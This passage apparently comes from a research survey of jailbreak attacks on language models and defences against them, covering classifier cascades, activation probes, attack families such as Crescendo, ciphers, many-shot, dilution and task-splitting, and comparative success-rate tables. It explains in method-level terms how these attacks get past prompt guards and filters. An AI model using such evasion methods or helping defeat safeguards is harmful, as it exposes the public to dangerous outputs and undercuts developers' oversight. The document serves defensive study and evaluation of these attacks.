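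The final system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for their original system. But the version of that system that Cunningham's team rebuilt refused only 0.073%, and the cascade refused less than the final system. The flag rate includes both correct refusals and false positives, and an average over all traffic can hide a much higher rate among chemists and biologists.

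### Can hidden requests slip past the first stage?

Fairoze and colleagues argued that screening in stages fails against encoded requests, because a first stage that uses little compute can't identify the messages that need further screening. Their argument, which followed tests of 14 prompt guards, holds for a first stage that reads only the prompt, but Anthropic's first stage also reads the answer. In controlled-release prompting, the target model writes out the decoded request in plain English, so even a small classifier could find it in the answer without decoding anything.

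The probe also passes on about 110 exchanges for every one the system refuses, so it only has to recognise that something is odd.

The probe can also benefit from the target model's decoding, because some trace of the decoded request probably appears in the activations. The theorem about fast prompt filters doesn't cover a filter that can read those activations.

The cascade might still miss some hidden requests. Cunningham and colleagues don't report testing it on controlled-release prompting, and Claude had already resisted that attack in 2025. A model with tools can also encrypt its answer, as Gemini did in Adversa's demonstration. Catching a split task still requires a sequential monitor.

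### Detecting concealed intent from activations

Anthropic's probe monitors the exchange as it unfolds, while other researchers have tried to detect a disguised request from the model's activations before it answers. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts produce consistent internal signals in several model families, strong enough to be used to detect the prompts and often to disrupt the attack.

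In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) built FrameShield, a detector for prompts that keep a harmful goal but change how they present it, for example as a scene in a film script. They had GPT-4.1 write prompts that combined the same goal with different presentations, or the same presentation with different goals. Adding plain requests brought the total to 6,269. They then trained a small neural network to split a model's activations into a part that mainly reflects the goal and a part that mainly reflects the presentation.

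FrameShield uses only how a prompt is presented. It learns what is typical from about 1,200 harmless prompts, measures how far a new prompt departs from them, and flags any that is more unusual than 95% of the harmless ones. On eight open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, the version that selects the most informative layer classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly. JBShield, an earlier activation-based detector, classified 59% to 75% correctly.

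With that threshold, FrameShield should wrongly flag about 5% of harmless prompts. That is 100 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's final system flagged. The rate could be higher for people whose harmless requests are unusual, such as novelists. The same collection of prompts also supplied the training data, the examples of typical presentation and the main test, so the results are weak evidence of how well FrameShield detects attacks written in a different style.

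*Truth Lies Deep* (Rahman, 2026) proposes checking the early layers, before the model has fully processed the cover story. Rahman trained linear probes on plainly harmful and plainly safe prompts, then tested them on 100 harmful requests disguised as stories, role-play or programming tasks, using three target models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Probes about 15% of the way through the layers detected 58% to 65% of the disguised requests, while probes on the last layer of two of the models detected only 18% and 22%.

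If this pattern holds, a model's early layers still carry a signal of harm when a request is framed as a story, but the story suppresses that signal in later layers. That would help explain why attacks like Deceptive Delight work. But all 100 test prompts were harmful and Rahman gives no false positive rate, so the early layers might respond to any dangerous subject, whether the prompt asks for a thriller or a set of instructions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe worked best when it used every layer, which suggests that later layers contain useful information too.

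Rahman acknowledges that attackers could design prompts to suppress the signal at whichever layer the detector uses. Ordinary jailbreaks may already have a similar effect. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that an internal score for harmful intent can be lower for jailbreaks that succeed than for those that fail, across different target models, kinds of attack and judges. One plausible reason is that jailbreaks often work because the model doesn't detect the harm. A detector based on that score would then mostly catch attacks the model would have refused anyway.

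*Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a detector's behaviour may depend on the examples that define normal prompts and those used to choose the threshold, as well as on the prompt. A service that sets its threshold using everyday chat could get many more false alarms when programmers or chemists start using it.

Anthropic's evaluation avoids part of this problem, because it measures how often a harmful answer gets through. But any detector of this kind needs access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model from another developer usually can't build one. A probe also has to be retrained for each new model.

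### Safeguards in use in 2026

Anthropic now uses a similar design against hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and passes on anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then decides, together with the probe, whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained it on harmful exchanges and on attacks written by automated testers, giving extra weight to long agent tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists cybersecurity and biology safeguards for Fable 5.2 as well.

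The hacking probe sorts traffic by topic, much like the first stage of OpenAI's biology filter, but it does so from the model's activations.

A much-publicised jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026 led Anthropic to accept more false positives. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software weaknesses despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users from June 12 until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as minor because much weaker models could do the same work. A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

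The episode also led Anthropic to draft a scale for rating such jailbreaks. Anthropic scores how much a method adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, the highest rating, for Fable 5.1, but a method with a lower rating could still be useful to an attacker.

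Several outside companies tested Fable 5.1 before its release. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests and 100 that could have harmful or legitimate uses. It got useful answers to two, both in the second group.

The most successful attempts used splitting. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce attacks on known software weaknesses. In ten sessions, its testers divided the work into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's rules allow, and never told the model the target or the overall aim. When they stated the aim, the safeguards blocked the request. Four of the ten sessions led to a working attack, and in each of the four a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve comparable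 results without Fable 5.1, but doesn't report testing this.

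## How these attacks compare with other jailbreaks

Five other families of jailbreak either leave the harmful request readable or disguise it in different ways from Deceptive Delight and controlled-release prompting.

### The other main families

Role-play jailbreaks tell the model to play a character without rules. Ready-made versions such as DAN spread online, and Shen and colleagues (2023) studied them. These old templates now fail on many models. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests into a well-known "Developer Mode" prompt and sent them to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The prompt worked for at most 1% of requests on each of the four OpenAI models, but for 72% on the Chinese model GLM-4.5. A newly written persona might work better because developers have not trained models against its wording.

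An optimised suffix is a string of apparent nonsense, found by a computer search, that the attacker adds to the end of a request. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known search, GCG, in 2023. GCG uses a model's weights to find a string that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with something like "Sure". Filters can often catch these strings because they look nothing like normal writing.

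Boundary Point Jailbreaking (Davies and colleagues, 2026) is a newer search that doesn't need the weights. It repeatedly queries a protected system and improves a string placed before the request until the filter lets the request through. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested it against the exchange classifier that the company uses to protect Claude. On 25 harmful biology requests, 92% to 100% of attempts got past the classifier, depending on the model. The classifier stopped most of the other 27 jailbreaks nearly every time. These figures count every exchange that the classifier didn't block, so they could include some in which the model refused. The search needs many queries, so monitoring across requests may be the best chance of catching it.

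In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced CipherChat, in which both the user and the model write in cipher. In tests by Xu and colleagues, CipherChat succeeded on 89% of requests with DeepSeek-V3 but only 3% with GPT-5 and 1% with o3. But newer models are not always safer, as Rivasseau's conversations in cipher with Gemini 3 Flash showed.

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a single prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) introduced the method and tested prompts with up to 256 dialogues. There appears to be no published success rate for the leading models of 2026.

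Crescendo, introduced by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, starts with a harmless question and escalates by referring to the model's own replies. It can get past safety training that stops other attacks. Circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful text, reduced the success of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. But *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks succeeded against this defense. Each attack could use ten turns and ten retries, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The model that scored the attacks also didn't always apply the researchers' definition of success.

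The table compares these families with the three ways of hiding a request. It describes typical cases, but attackers often combine methods. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 used a cipher, and several of those also used a persona.

| Family | Defence bypassed | What a filter receives | Turns | Access needed | Effect on answer quality | Most promising countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
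| Role-play | Safety training | Plain request with a persona | 1 | Chat | Small loss on strong models | Input and output filters |
| Optimised suffix | Safety training; newer versions also bypass filters | Plain request with odd text | 1, after a long search | Weights or many queries | Almost none | Filter for unnatural text; monitoring of repeated queries |
| Cipher with coded answers | Safety training and filters | Code in both directions | 1 or more | Chat | Large loss on weak models | Exchange classifier |
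| Many-shot | Safety training | Many readable harmful examples | 1 | Long inputs | Little loss | Checking or changing the prompt |
| Crescendo | Safety training; filters that read single messages | Messages that slowly approach the harm | Several | Chat | Unknown | Filter that reads the whole conversation |
| Dilution | Safety training; some prompt guards | Harmful request among harmless material | 1 to 3 | Chat | Unclear | Scoring each part separately |
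| Delayed decoding | Prompt guard | Encoded text with instructions | 1 or 2 | Chat, sometimes long inputs | Probably small if the answer is in plain language | Output filter |
| Splitting | Any check on single requests | Harmless-looking steps | Several, often in separate sessions | Chat, often with a weaker model | Some loss when the steps miss part of the task | Monitoring across steps and sessions |

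### Crescendo and Deceptive Delight

Crescendo and Deceptive Delight both use several turns, but Deceptive Delight introduces the harmful topic earlier. Crescendo starts with harmless questions about a related subject, then asks for more detail on something the model has just mentioned. Deceptive Delight names the harmful topic in the first message, along with two unrelated, pleasant subjects, and asks for a story about all three.

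A prompt guard can find the unsafe topic in Deceptive Delight by reading the first message, but a Crescendo attack may contain no single message that reveals it. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector has to consider the dialogue's history, because a score for a single prompt can't capture an intent spread over several turns.

Crescendo also takes more work than the fixed plan of Deceptive Delight, since each message depends on the model's last reply. Research tools use a second language model to write the messages. If the target model refuses, the tool discards that exchange and tries a different wording at the same point in the conversation. But the service still receives the discarded messages, and a monitor could look for accounts that repeatedly abandon refused requests.

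### Long prompts that teach and long prompts that exhaust

Many-shot jailbreaking and controlled-release prompting both benefit from long inputs, but for different reasons. In many-shot jailbreaking, a longer prompt can hold more examples that teach the model to comply. Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, and they improve with more examples. Anthropic found that harmful answers from Claude 2.0 followed the same kind of power law as harmless tasks learned this way, in which each doubling of the examples improves the result by the same proportion. Larger models often needed fewer examples, perhaps because they are better at learning from a prompt.

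The extra text in controlled-release prompting is there only to exhaust the prompt guard's resources, not to teach the model to comply. Fairly short messages worked on Gemini, so an input length limit that stops many-shot jailbreaking might not stop this attack.

A many-shot prompt is also readable, so a filter that sampled a few of its dialogues would find harmful questions with helpful answers. A sample of a controlled-release prompt would contain only ciphertext. When Anthropic trained a model to refuse many-shot prompts, the attack still worked with more examples. Classifying and modifying the prompt worked better, in one case reducing the success rate from 61% to 2%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one fixed example of safe behaviour to the end of the prompt, and reports a substantial reduction in the success rate with little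 downside. The added example may strengthen the target model's refusals, but it can't help a guard decode a controlled-release prompt.

Attackers can also use length to dilute a harmful request. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) added long harmless text to harmful requests and found that success depended on where the request appeared. With a fixed computing budget, lengthening the text could work better than making more attempts.

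### Ten jailbreaks against six filters

In a December 2025 study, Xin and colleagues tested ten jailbreaks against six filters, using the same 417 harmful requests. The table shows six of the attacks on GPT-4o, with LlamaGuard checking both the prompt and the answer. Percentages are of all attempts, including those the model refused.

| Attack | Successful without a filter | Prompt flagged | Answer flagged | Passed both checks |
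|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a second model keeps rewriting the prompt) | 54% | 38% | 25% | 48% |
| DrAttack (splits the request within one prompt) | 36% | 66% | 75% | 17% |
| CodeChameleon (delayed decoding) | 71% | 39% | 85% | 13% |
| DeepInception (stories within stories) | 5% | 88% | 4% | 13% |
| Crescendo | 43% | 95% | 11% | 4% |
| ReNeLLM (rewords the request and hides it in a task) | 76% | 90% | 93% | 3% |

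An attack's success rate without a filter is a poor guide to how well it works with one. ReNeLLM had the highest success rate of the six without a filter, but only 3% of its attempts passed both checks. An attempt can also pass both checks without succeeding. DeepInception passed 13% of the time but succeeded on only 5% of requests even without a filter, so many of the answers that passed must have been harmless.

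There is reason to doubt Xin and colleagues' conclusion that filters can detect Crescendo effectively. All six filters flagged Crescendo's prompts at almost the same rate as plain harmful requests, although an attack that avoids stating its aim should be harder to detect. For example, OpenAI's moderation API flagged 76% of the Crescendo prompts and 77% of the plain requests, LlamaGuard 95% and 96%, and InjecGuard 46% of both. The filters may have received the original requests instead of the attacker's messages, or conversations that ended by stating the request openly.

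The results for the answers are less encouraging. LlamaGuard flagged only 11% of the answers in the Crescendo conversations, although the judge counted 43% as successful attacks, so checking the answers caught at most about a quarter of the successes.

### Conspicuous attacks and normal-looking questions

Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters how suspicious a prompt looks. They gave each of 11 models a second copy of itself as a prompt guard, which rated every request from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless) and blocked those below 2. Each of the eight jailbreaks used a single message, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The table shows averages over the 11 models.

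| How the attack presents the request | Successful without the guard | Passed the guard | Successful with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| As part of a computer program | 61.3% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| As stories within stories | 52.4% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| In cipher | 49.4% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| As reversed text | 48.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| With the "Developer Mode" prompt | 10.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| As a question about the past | 56.6% | 75.1% | 42.8% |
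| As help with writing a novel | 54.1% | 49.6% | 34.6% |
| As material for staff training | 16.1% | 52.6% | 9.5% |

The guard blocked most of the conspicuous prompts but let through about half or more of the prompts that looked like ordinary questions. The guard and the target were the same model, so the guard was as capable as the target. As with DeepSeek-R1 in the controlled-release tests, a model acting as the guard would often block a prompt that it obeyed when acting as the target.

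The averages combine very different results for different models. GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini let through 1% to 4% of the novel-writing prompts, whereas GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 let through 82% to 100%. But GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini let through 49% to 86% of the questions about the past.

A history question may also produce a less useful answer. The judge counted an answer as a success if it contained any information that someone could plausibly misuse, so an account of how criminals once worked could qualify without helping anyone repeat the crime. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates don't show whether the answers were correct or practical.

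They then designed their own attack, which surrounds the request with realistic details of a situation where someone might innocently ask about it. The better version succeeded on 95.3% of requests, and on 90.9% with the guard in place. With GPT-5 and the guard, it succeeded on 89%. When the researchers described the attack's pattern to a guard based on o4-mini, that guard let through only 15% of the prompts from the same requests.

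They didn't measure how many harmless messages the improved guard would block. This matters because people do ask such questions. In a survey of 95 people, 54% wanted a model to answer someone who asked about common scams so they could protect their parents, but only 13% wanted it to explain how somebody had made a bomb in a school laboratory.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can get an answer from a model and still leave the attacker with a bad one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, jailbroke them, and compared their accuracy with that of the unrestricted model:

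tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy covers only questions the model answered. If a model normally gets 80% right and gets 60% right when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is 25%.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR's tax was as high as 91%, which would leave the model solving only about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy only slightly but often failed to get an answer, succeeding on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Across the eight attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between success rate and tax.

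An attacker needs the model to answer and the answer to be correct. If an attack gets an answer 90% of the time and 10% of those answers are correct, it yields nine correct answers in 100 tries, while an attack that gets an answer 20% of the time, with 90% of them correct, yields 18.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models didn't lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite when they tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of biology questions. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. Opus lost only 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

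The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. PAIR has another model rewrite the prompt, and even a very capable target can't recover details lost in the rewriting. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, which preserve the question for any model that can decode it. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and reported the best result, which is realistic for a persistent attacker but lowers the measured tax. One of the ten was asking the model to decode first, as controlled release does, but no single approach was best for more than 20% of the jailbreaks.

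The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that required more reasoning. Across all models, the loss averaged 21.8% on graduate-level science questions and 12.0% on questions that mainly tested biological knowledge. In a preliminary test on an agent task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. A jailbreak may therefore reduce performance only a little when the attacker wants a few facts, but a lot when they want an agent to complete a long project.

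### Why success rates from different papers don't rank attacks

Xin's team and Xu's team both tested DeepInception on GPT-4o, with GPT-4 as the judge. Xin's team measured a success rate of 5%, and Xu's team measured 68%. The two studies used different sets of requests and gave the judge different instructions. Comparing the 5% with another paper's result for Crescendo would therefore reveal almost nothing about which attack is better.

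Different judges can report very different success rates for the same answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) had four judges score 596 answers, about 45% of which human annotators had labelled harmful. Gao's figures for the judges' errors imply success rates of about 53% for the HarmBench classifier and about 36%, 8% and 3% for three small general models. Better judge models or instructions would probably narrow the gap.

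Judges can also favour some kinds of attack over others. When Gao added a line presenting otherwise unchanged harmful text as dialogue from a novel, the three general models reversed 41% to 60% of their correct "harmful" verdicts. Such judges could underestimate how well Deceptive Delight and other attacks that produce stories work.

Other judges instead overcount successes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judging methods with human labels. On one set of answers that contained no refusals, more than a third of the successes reported by JailbreakBench's method were failures according to the human labels. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores each one, made the fewest errors.

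A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this kind of bias. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable, with a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, it reports success rates of 60% and 46%.

The test requests may also differ in how harmful they are. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Models answered 31% to 52% of the set without a jailbreak. An attack tested on such requests will look stronger than one tested on requests for weapons.

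Even tests of the same attack can use different settings. The Crescendo tests on the model with circuit breakers allowed ten turns and ten retries, whereas *PsychoPass* (2026) allowed eight turns and two retries.

Comparisons within one study can be more reliable. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) found that two judges disagreed about absolute success rates but ranked 79 models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.87. But that result is about ranking models, and a judge that is less accurate on stories or ciphers could still rank the attacks in the wrong order.
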